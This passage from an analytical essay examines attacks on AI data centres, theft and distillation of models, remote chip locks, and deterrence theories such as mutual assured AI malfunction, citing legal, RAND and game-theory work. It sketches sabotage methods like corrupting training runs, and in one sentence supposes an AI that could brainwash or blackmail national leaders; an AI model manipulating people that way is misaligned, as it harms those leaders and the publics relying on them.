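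The largest project in doubt is Stargate UAE, an AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. Its planners originally intended the whole complex to cover ten square miles. Iran has threatened it by name, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing the plan. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin adds that insuring such assets in the Gulf is getting more expensive, and that neither Amazon nor its competitors there can promise customers that there won't be more attacks.

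An attacker can do economic damage with threats alone by raising the price of insurance. Ordinary property policies usually exclude acts of war, so an owner has to buy separate cover or bear the risk. If war cover costs 1 percent of a site's value each year, the owner of a $10 billion campus pays $100 million a year whether or not anyone attacks it. Iran could raise that price at no cost to itself each time it issues a believable warning.

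The debate has reached countries that are not at war. Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) reports a United Nations adviser's view that Europe should slow down and reconsider where it builds its "AI factories". Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. If owners avoid exposed regions, more of the world's compute will end up in countries with strong air defences or nuclear weapons. That would leave fewer data centres that are easy to sabotage or capture.

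### When a data centre is a lawful target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows an army to attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage. Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers consider these rules binding on every state.

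Russia's claim about intelligence data and Iran's about support for the American military both concern the first test, and either could be true of a particular building. Each country would still have to show what it gained by destroying the building. Ukraine can't legally justify its strikes as retaliation, because the treaty forbids reprisals against civilian objects. It would have to point to military work at Yandex's sites. For the unfinished Sberbank centre, it would have to argue from purpose, meaning Russia's intended use of the building.

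Part of the disagreement is about economic targets. The United States holds that an army may attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil that pays for weapons. Most other governments and scholars who have addressed the question want a closer link to the fighting. On the American view, a data centre that earns large tax revenues might qualify even if it handled no military data. As software does more of a country's work, more of its computing would become a lawful target under that view.

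Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is that it is not. Under that view, an attacker who erased civilian records without damaging any equipment would escape some of these rules. The rules clearly cover a missile strike that damages equipment, but the dispute still affects how much weight a commander must give to the files destroyed with the servers.

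Copies complicate the weighing of military advantage against civilian harm. A strike on a data centre is harder to justify if the army using it can move its work to another site within minutes, because destroying the first site then brings little military advantage. But good civilian backups reduce the harm to civilians, which makes the strike easier to justify.

Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war. The treaty also requires defending governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as they feasibly can. Commercial clouds do the opposite when they run an army's programs on the same machines as a hospital's and automatically move both between buildings. Each extra copy of a military system makes that system harder to destroy,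 but it may also make another building full of civilian data a lawful target.

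## Observed theft and disablement: copied models and locked machines

An attacker that wants a rival's software or hardware for its own use gains nothing by bombing a data centre. Stealing copies of software could replace some wars, and a remote lock on the machines could provide some of the protection that skilled people used to give.

### What the owner loses

Copy theft deprives the owner of exclusivity, which is worth most when nobody else can do the same work. If a company had the only model that could design a certain kind of drug, it would have to cut its prices once a thief sold the same service. The theft would do little harm to a company that already had a dozen equally good competitors.

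If a thief copies a secret model that a state relies on, the state can lose more than income. The thief can question the same saved model as often as it likes, as the captor of an emulated mind could, and whatever misleads the copy will probably mislead the original too. The state may not discover the theft for months, because the original is still in place.

### Google's supercomputer designs

The first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage concerned documents, not model weights, and a judge has since overturned it. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the material included designs for Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software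 that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that Google had spent over ten years developing. Ding got much less out of them. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anybody. His lawyers pointed out in a memo that the judge had found he never used the secrets to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

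Ding had the blueprints but not Google's engineers, suppliers or factories, so the case fits the old argument that a thief can't steal a skilled workforce. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the same judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so the case is weak evidence about what a state could do. It is also weak evidence about the theft of model weights, because weights contain the skill itself.

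A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). For the theft counts, Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The US government has appealed, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to him. Beijing promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

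A trial and some sanctions are a milder response than a bombing would bring. Any threat to punish a state for theft is also weaker because the state's involvement is hard to prove. A government can act on less proof than a criminal court needs, but it still has to persuade its allies.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic says they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, about 1 percent.

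The accusations grew during the year. In February OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. That month Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, more than nine times its February total for all three companies, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

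Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a Chinese industry expert who says the technique is common and the accusations are meant to hold China back. Counting exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

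A distiller imitates some of the stronger model's abilities but still has to train its own model. Anthropic says that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. A distiller also needs the owner's service to keep running. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Bombing the data centres that ran Claude would have left MiniMax unable to continue distilling it. A state whose companies rely on distillation therefore has a reason to leave its rival's hardware alone, much as a trading partner does, while a state that has stolen the weights has no such reason until it wants the next version.

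### Who could steal the weights

None of these accusations involves stolen weights. The best-known case of a model's weights getting out was a leak. About a week after Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, somebody posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta could not recall them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts possible thieves by the resources they can commit. A criminal group might have ten professionals, several months and $1 million. A standard operation by a leading intelligence service might have a hundred people, a year and $10 million. The top category is a state that makes stealing one model a priority and gives a thousand experts several years and up to $1 billion. Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet protect its weights against an effort of that size.

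A billion dollars is about the cost of one large data centre and far less than the cost of a major war. The states most likely to succeed at theft also tend to be the ones strong enough to consider an invasion, so theft is an alternative for the states whose choice matters most. Developers and thieves have both had two years since the study to improve their methods.

### What a stolen model is worth a year later

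A stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief can develop it further, while the cost of matching it falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

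Suppose a thief steals a model when its owner charges $1 per task, and can run the copy for 40 cents per task. A year later, other companies charge about 8 cents for work of the same quality, so running the stolen model costs five times as much as buying the work. The theft had stopped saving money after about four months.

Other estimates give different dates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the price falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. If the decline slows steadily, the price drops about 39-fold in the first year, which is the most relevant figure for someone who steals the newest model.

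| Estimate | Fall over the first year | Market price of a $1 task after a year | Months until buying is cheaper than running the stolen model at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower mathematics test | 3.23-fold | 31 cents | 9.4 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 7.7 cents | 4.3 |
| Faster mathematics test | 24.5-fold | 4.1 cents | 3.4 |
| Roodman and Bye, newest models | about 39-fold | 2.6 cents | 2.5 |

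The real decline may be slower. The thief's running costs also fall as it buys better chips and finds more efficient ways to run the model. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that prices have fallen partly because AI companies are selling at a loss. Another commenter expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly, because it includes retries and human checking.

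The thief may also be unable to buy what it needs, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to Chinese companies, but it could download a free model instead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that free models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because newer leading models are smarter and also cheaper to run at any given level of ability. The same reasoning applies to a thief trying to compete using an old copy.

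How long a stolen model keeps its military value depends on how it is used. An army could use it to find flaws in enemy software and do all the damage within a few weeks. A state could also use it to help build its own next model, and still benefit long after the stolen copy was out of date.

### Stealing instead of invading

Copy theft may also weaken the motive for preventive attack. In the invented territory where hardware does the work, a far-sighted country would attack early if it expected its rival's chance of victory to rise by more than about 52 percentage points. If it expected a rise of 60 points but could cut that to 30 by stealing the rival's model, it would do better to steal the model and keep the peace.

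This helps only if the rival's growing strength comes from its software. If it comes from data centres, the temptation to capture them remains, and a remote lock is meant to remove that temptation.

### Harvesters that would not start

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership. CNN, relying on a Ukrainian businessman familiar with the theft, reported that some of them went to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away. The owners tracked the machines by GPS. The combine harvesters wouldn't start when they arrived because somebody had locked them remotely.

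The lock kept the thieves from harvesting with the machines, but the dealership still lost its stock. The lock didn't prevent the theft, perhaps because the thieves didn't know about it. According to the businessman, they were looking for someone to bypass the lock and could still make some money by selling the machines for parts.

Experts with enough time and access can sometimes remove such a lock. In 2022 several Polish trains would not start after maintenance at an independent workshop. The workshop hired Dragon Sector, a hacking group, which found code that disabled trains after they had spent time at certain workshops. The group got the trains running again. The manufacturer, Newag, denied adding the code.

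### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its biggest customer is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the two companies could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, a claim China can't test without invading. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that they could do this, and the government had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk.

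The factories might stop even without a switch. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Brooks makes the same point about production spread across borders. An invader that unlocked the machines would still need those suppliers once it had used up any stocks it captured.

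Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a harsher version in *Broken Nest* (2021), in which Taiwan would threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China attacked. This threat might deter a government that wanted the chips, but China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed. American AI companies also depend on the factories, so some Chinese leaders might see their destruction as an advantage.

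### Checking where a chip is

Proposed security features for AI chips are mostly meant to stop smuggling, but they could also help against seizure. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A thief can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the key and putting it in another device close to the server.

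A location check alone would show the owner that its chips had moved, but it wouldn't stop them from working. If an invader seized the data centre and left the chips in place, the check would show no change. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (2024), describes chips that need a renewable licence to run at full capacity. If nobody renews the licence, the chip slows down or stops.

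### What an attacker has to believe

A lock deters only if the attacker knows about it before deciding to attack. In the invented territory of machines, the attacker's expected gain disappears if it believes the lock has about a 17 percent chance of holding. That threshold is low because the attack was barely worthwhile even without a lock. If the war cost the attacker 20 instead of 40, its expected gain would be 0.7 × (15 + 51 × (1 − q)) − 20, where q is the chance that the lock holds, 51 is the value of the surviving hardware and 15 is the value of land and energy. The lock would then deter only if q were at least about 73 percent.

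Even a lock that an attacker eventually removes can eliminate much of the profit from capturing chips, because their share of the world's compute shrinks while they sit idle. At the 2026 pace of growth, that share would halve in about nine months.

No lock protects against an attacker that wants to deny its rival the machines. A captured data centre full of disabled chips is as useless to its former owner as a bombed one, unless the owner recovers it. The attacker might not have to capture the data centre, because an owner that expected to lose it might disable the chips first.

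### A lock that an enemy could use

Anything that lets an owner disable thousands of machines at once could let a saboteur do the same. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers got into the network that the American company Viasat used to manage its customers' satellite modems. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and operators lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems.

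Nvidia used the same argument in August 2025 when it opposed building remote off-switches into its chips, saying they would be a gift to hackers. It had a commercial interest, because foreign customers may avoid chips that an American company or government can turn off, but the danger is real. A missile strike in the invented territory destroyed 40 percent of the hardware at a cost of 10, whereas somebody who stole the key to a lock shared by all the chips could stop all of the hardware for less. The owner could recover faster than from a bombing if the lock left the chips intact and the saboteur hadn't changed the key.

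In one of the two main designs, a chip stops only when it receives a command, so an invader can defeat the lock by cutting the data cable. In the other, a chip stops when its licence runs out. Cutting the cable then eventually triggers the lock, which also lets a saboteur shut down a data centre without touching it. A 30-day licence gives the owner up to 30 days to restore the connection, but it also gives an invader up to 30 days to use the chips. Requiring several people in different countries to approve a shutdown would make a stolen key less dangerous but slow the response to an invasion.

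A lock also gives its maker power over the buyer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown functions in chips made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any. A country that shares this fear may prefer to build its own chips without locks, which would protect it from its supplier but leave it with hardware that an invader could use immediately.

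## Forecasts and simulations: would a state strike a rival's AI project?

A remote lock does not hinder an attacker that wants to disable a rival's machines rather than seize them. Such an attacker fears what the rival's AI will be able to do later, so it attacks early, as the declining state does in Powell's model. No government has openly attacked another country's AI project for this reason, so analysts have had to rely on strategic theory, formal models and role-playing exercises.

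### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed turning this fear into a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a state tries to dominate the others by building it, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the project before they find out whether the state can control the result. The rivals would be in danger either way, because a state in control of the AI could use it against them, and an AI that nobody controlled could threaten everyone.

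A rival would begin covertly, using spies to learn where the project was running and how far it had got. Hackers or disloyal employees could then tamper with the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the rival could act more openly, using malicious code to shut down the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on the data centre would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI.

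The leader is meant to avoid sprinting for dominance because its rival would wreck the project, and the rival is meant to leave a leader that isn't sprinting alone because an attack would be unnecessary and would invite retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make the standoff more stable, they want states to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

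A state leading in AI could try to escape the threat by building its data centre deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to take years longer and cost far more, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach the machines.

### How much delay a strike buys

If the weights, the code and the staff's know-how survive elsewhere, destroying a cluster of chips only delays the rival's project. The length of the delay depends mostly on how much other compute the rival has.

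Suppose a training run takes six months on one cluster, and a strike destroys the cluster halfway through. Building a replacement takes 12 months. If the owner has spare machines elsewhere, it can move the run to them within a month. The run then proceeds at a speed proportional to the number of spare machines until it finishes or the new cluster takes over.

| Spare compute, compared with the lost cluster | Delay if a copy of the half-trained model survives | Delay if training has to start again |
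|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 15 months |
| One tenth | 10.9 months | 13.9 months |
| One half | 4 months | 9.5 months |
| Equal | 1 month | 4 months |

In this example, spare machines protect the project better than backups do. An owner with a backup but no other machines loses a year, while an owner with a full spare cluster but no backup loses four months.

Ten small data centres may not be able to replace one large one, since a training run is hard to split between distant sites. But the owner of a destroyed data centre may have a lot of other compute to choose from. Epoch AI has found that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute, and in an emergency a government could order other customers off the machines. The United States also has far more compute than China. Destroying one American cluster would probably delay the United States less than destroying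 one Chinese cluster would delay China, so the threat of malfunction is stronger against China.

The value of delaying a rival's project depends on how far behind the attacker is. If the attacker trails by six months, a 12-month delay puts it six months ahead, but a four-month delay leaves it two months behind. Retaliation that delayed the attacker's project by the same amount would restore the original gap.

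Quiet tampering may do more harm to a well-backed-up project than a missile strike. If hackers corrupt the training in its first month and nobody notices until the fifth, every copy saved in between is also corrupt. The project loses four months of work even though its chips are intact.

An attack on the researchers could have the longest-lasting effect. In Waldinger's study of German science, the lasting damage came from losing scientists, and AI research still depends on people to decide what is worth trying.

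### Knowing what to hit, and when

Three RAND researchers criticised the proposal in the month it appeared (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025). Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

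Whether an attacker would need to hit hundreds of targets depends on how much spare compute the rival has. Destroying one cluster would be enough if no other could train the model, but if the rival had several of the same size, the attacker would have to destroy most of them on the same day or keep attacking. Ukraine showed in 2026 that cheap drones could shut down large data centres deep inside Russia, a nuclear-armed state. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and it did not have to stop all Russian computing to achieve its aims.

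Another objection is that spies could not judge a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5 percent of years, and an intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 percent of those years but also in 10 percent of the others. Only about a third of its alarms would be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would attack harmless projects about twice as often as dangerous ones. Real intelligence could easily be less accurate, since model abilities are becoming harder to measure even for testers who have access to the models.

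The threat of attack might also encourage the rush to superintelligence that it is meant to prevent. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack. That gives the leading state a reason to hurry and to hide its progress, which gives its rival a reason to strike on weaker evidence. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

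Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that critics mistake self-defence for aggression. It argues that a state seeking total dominance is the one using coercion, and that threatening to sabotage its project can be a proportionate way to keep some balance of power. This moral argument is reasonable if the rival really is seeking dominance, but it doesn't help a government that can't tell whether its rival is doing so.

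### Whether AGI could defeat a nuclear power

A state that would survive losing the AI race has less reason to attack a rival's project. Fearon made this case in an essay for a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a strong enough army or strong enough allies to keep out an invader. A nuclear power can destroy the invader's cities even if its own army is losing. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

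AGI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both unlikely because each depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If a disarming strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the strike would have a 37 percent chance of success. The defender could lower those odds further by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons at sea or in the attacker's own country.

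Fearon asks what even a superintelligent machine could not do, so his argument has the advantage of not depending on when AGI arrives or how it works. But he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also expects AI to help states take territory that is less vital, in some cases even from a nuclear power, so a rival could still lose something it cared about.

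Nuclear weapons also make a preventive attack more dangerous for the attacker. Under Powell's condition, no shift in power is large enough to justify such an attack if war would destroy at least half of what the two sides are fighting over. A government that expected a strike on a data centre to end in nuclear war would therefore have no reason to order it. It might still order the strike if it expected its rival to accept the loss of some machines, as the players in Lin-Greenberg's war game did when they lost a drone.

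Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the fear that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI would make this possible. But they warn that other governments might still risk nuclear war to prevent it if they believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage and would use it to end their independence.

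### Who would attack whom

Karl Mueller's essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues focuses on the decision to attack. He expects large strikes between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because their consequences are obvious. A small cyberattack or an unexplained fire is harder to deter, because the victim may never learn who was responsible and few people would believe a threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons.

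Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI sector may not deter an attack either. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen." For example, if the leader's project is worth 100 to the leader and the follower's is worth 30 to the follower, the follower would accept the destruction of both if it counted each unit of the leader's loss as a gain of more than 0.3 for itself. Mueller concludes that a threat has to include greater harm than damage to the attacker's AI.

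China may not want to stop American AI. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, take what it can through espionage, and then try to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would interrupt the research China hoped to copy. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley. It advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

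*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that China would probably have time to notice and act if an AI takeoff lasted months to years, but that an unexpected breakthrough could catch it off guard. The paper adds that China might hold back because even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

The most direct attempt to judge the odds is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Assuming that rapid progress toward AGI continues, Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, though an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI seemed more likely to them than an attack to prevent one. A later version,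 *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

A state that already has AGI may be the more likely attacker because it can see what it would lose, and because its rival probably has fewer machines to fall back on. It would also have a motive to attack if the rival stole a copy of its model, because it couldn't get the copy back but could destroy the data centres where the rival planned to run it.

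The newsletter Import AI highlights one of the variables, whether leaders believe in powerful AI, because leaders who don't have little reason to attack. AI experts who warn a government about how much AI could change the world may therefore also give it a reason for war. Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He admits that the American government can't do much to stop companies from overselling it, because they have strong incentives to make bold predictions to investors.

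On the likelihood of preventive conflict, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. Scenarios can show which conditions would tempt a leader to attack, but nobody can count how often such conditions have led to war, because no country has yet come close to a monopoly on AGI. Much of the disagreement is about the future of AI rather than deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a sudden bid for dominance, while Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would prompt an attack.

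### The race as a game

Formal models avoid this dispute by treating the size of the prize as an unknown. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If either chooses the faster pace, both lose c, which represents the danger of a catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

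If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the expression equals 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and expect 50 each, although they would have expected 60 each at the baseline pace. If c is 20, neither gains by accelerating alone, so the baseline pace is stable. A race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by joining in.

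Abraham and colleagues did not model attacks, but their formula can show what a threat of sabotage would have to achieve. Sabotage makes the faster country less likely to come first. If the threat raised x from 0.3 to 0.4, the left side would fall to 8, and the baseline pace would become stable even with c at 10. The threat could therefore work even if the sabotage was not certain to succeed. But if the target had a full spare cluster and a strike delayed it by one month, x would hardly change. The calculation also leaves out the damage from any war that the sabotage started.

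In a longer version of the game, each country keeps to its chosen pace and earns ordinary profits from AI every round until AGI arrives. With c at 10, x back at 0.3 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, the baseline pace is stable if it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close.

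A model like this can show which beliefs would make racing rational, but not which beliefs governments hold. It also treats the two countries as identical and assumes they agree about the benefits and dangers of AGI. In reality, the United States has much more compute than China, and people disagree about the dangers even within one country.

### Rehearsing a crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Day After AGI, a series of RAND role-playing exercises in which participants have to make choices. Each scenario presents an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of progress toward a future transformed by AI. A participant playing the National Security Advisor leads a discussion of what the crisis means.

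Girven reports that a RAND team ran 52 of these two-hour games in a year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours. That averages about 13 players per game and six games per scenario. Exercises on this scale can reveal options and misunderstandings that a formal model misses, but six games per scenario are too few to estimate how often a real government would order a strike.

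*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run over four years, in which players explore possible AI futures. The facilitators found that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. Because these findings are facilitators' observations, they can't show why a crisis turned out as it did.

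An experiment modelled on Lin-Greenberg's drone game would better isolate a cause. Researchers could tell some teams that their rival had one large cluster and others that it had three, then compare how many recommended a strike. This would directly test whether teams are less likely to attack when a strike would delay the rival only briefly.

### Riding out an attack

If spare compute makes a strike less useful, a country can protect itself by adding more compute. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI sector resilient enough to withstand an attack. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and would neither win the race nor slow it down.

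Mazarr proposes something similar under the name Resilient Equilibrium. He would hide and disperse parts of the AI sector, defend and harden others, and build in redundancy. He would also prepare the rest of society for disruption, because he thinks an accumulation of smaller dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism, is more likely than a sudden bid for dominance.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only as long as each side can wreck the other's project. In the invented training run, adding a full spare cluster cuts the delay from a strike from 12 months to one. That would discourage a strike, but it would also remove the threat that was supposed to keep the leader from rushing ahead. Mueller points out more generally that a country can't maximise its protection and also reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

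The United States could become resilient more easily than most countries because its AI sector is already large and varied, but doing so would still be expensive. Extra sites and tighter security slow the work, and Mueller expects private companies to resist these measures if they aren't convinced of the need. A defender also has to find every weak point, because an attacker needs only one. A dozen spare data centres would give little lasting protection if they all relied on the same chip factory. Mueller adds that even a small chance of success can justify an attack that costs very little, as some cyberattacks do.

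Building up resilience could provoke an attack. A rival that expected the leader's project to be out of reach in two years would have a reason to strike this year. The other half of the rideout strategy may reduce this danger. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. A country that expects to survive its rival's AGI has less need to stop the rival from building it, whether that country is China or the United States.

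### Promising not to use the advantage

The leader could also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States commit to not threatening the survival of other countries, even if AI made that easy. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because breaking the promise could bring lasting dominance. The people in charge may also change, or come to want different things once they have that much power.

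Partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a strike. Patell and Guest note that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one aggressively. If the rival gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. Persuading it that American aggression is half as likely would cut this to about 6 percent, which might be too low to justify risking a nuclear war.

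Public promises are the simplest measure. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for a model's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. The leaders of the two governments discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

Verifying such promises would be difficult. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would expose secrets. Copying makes verification even harder, because a government could show inspectors a model with the agreed restrictions, or delete a dangerous one in front of them, and keep an unrestricted copy elsewhere. It would have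 more trouble hiding the data centre needed to run millions of copies, so limits on hardware would be easier to check than limits on software.
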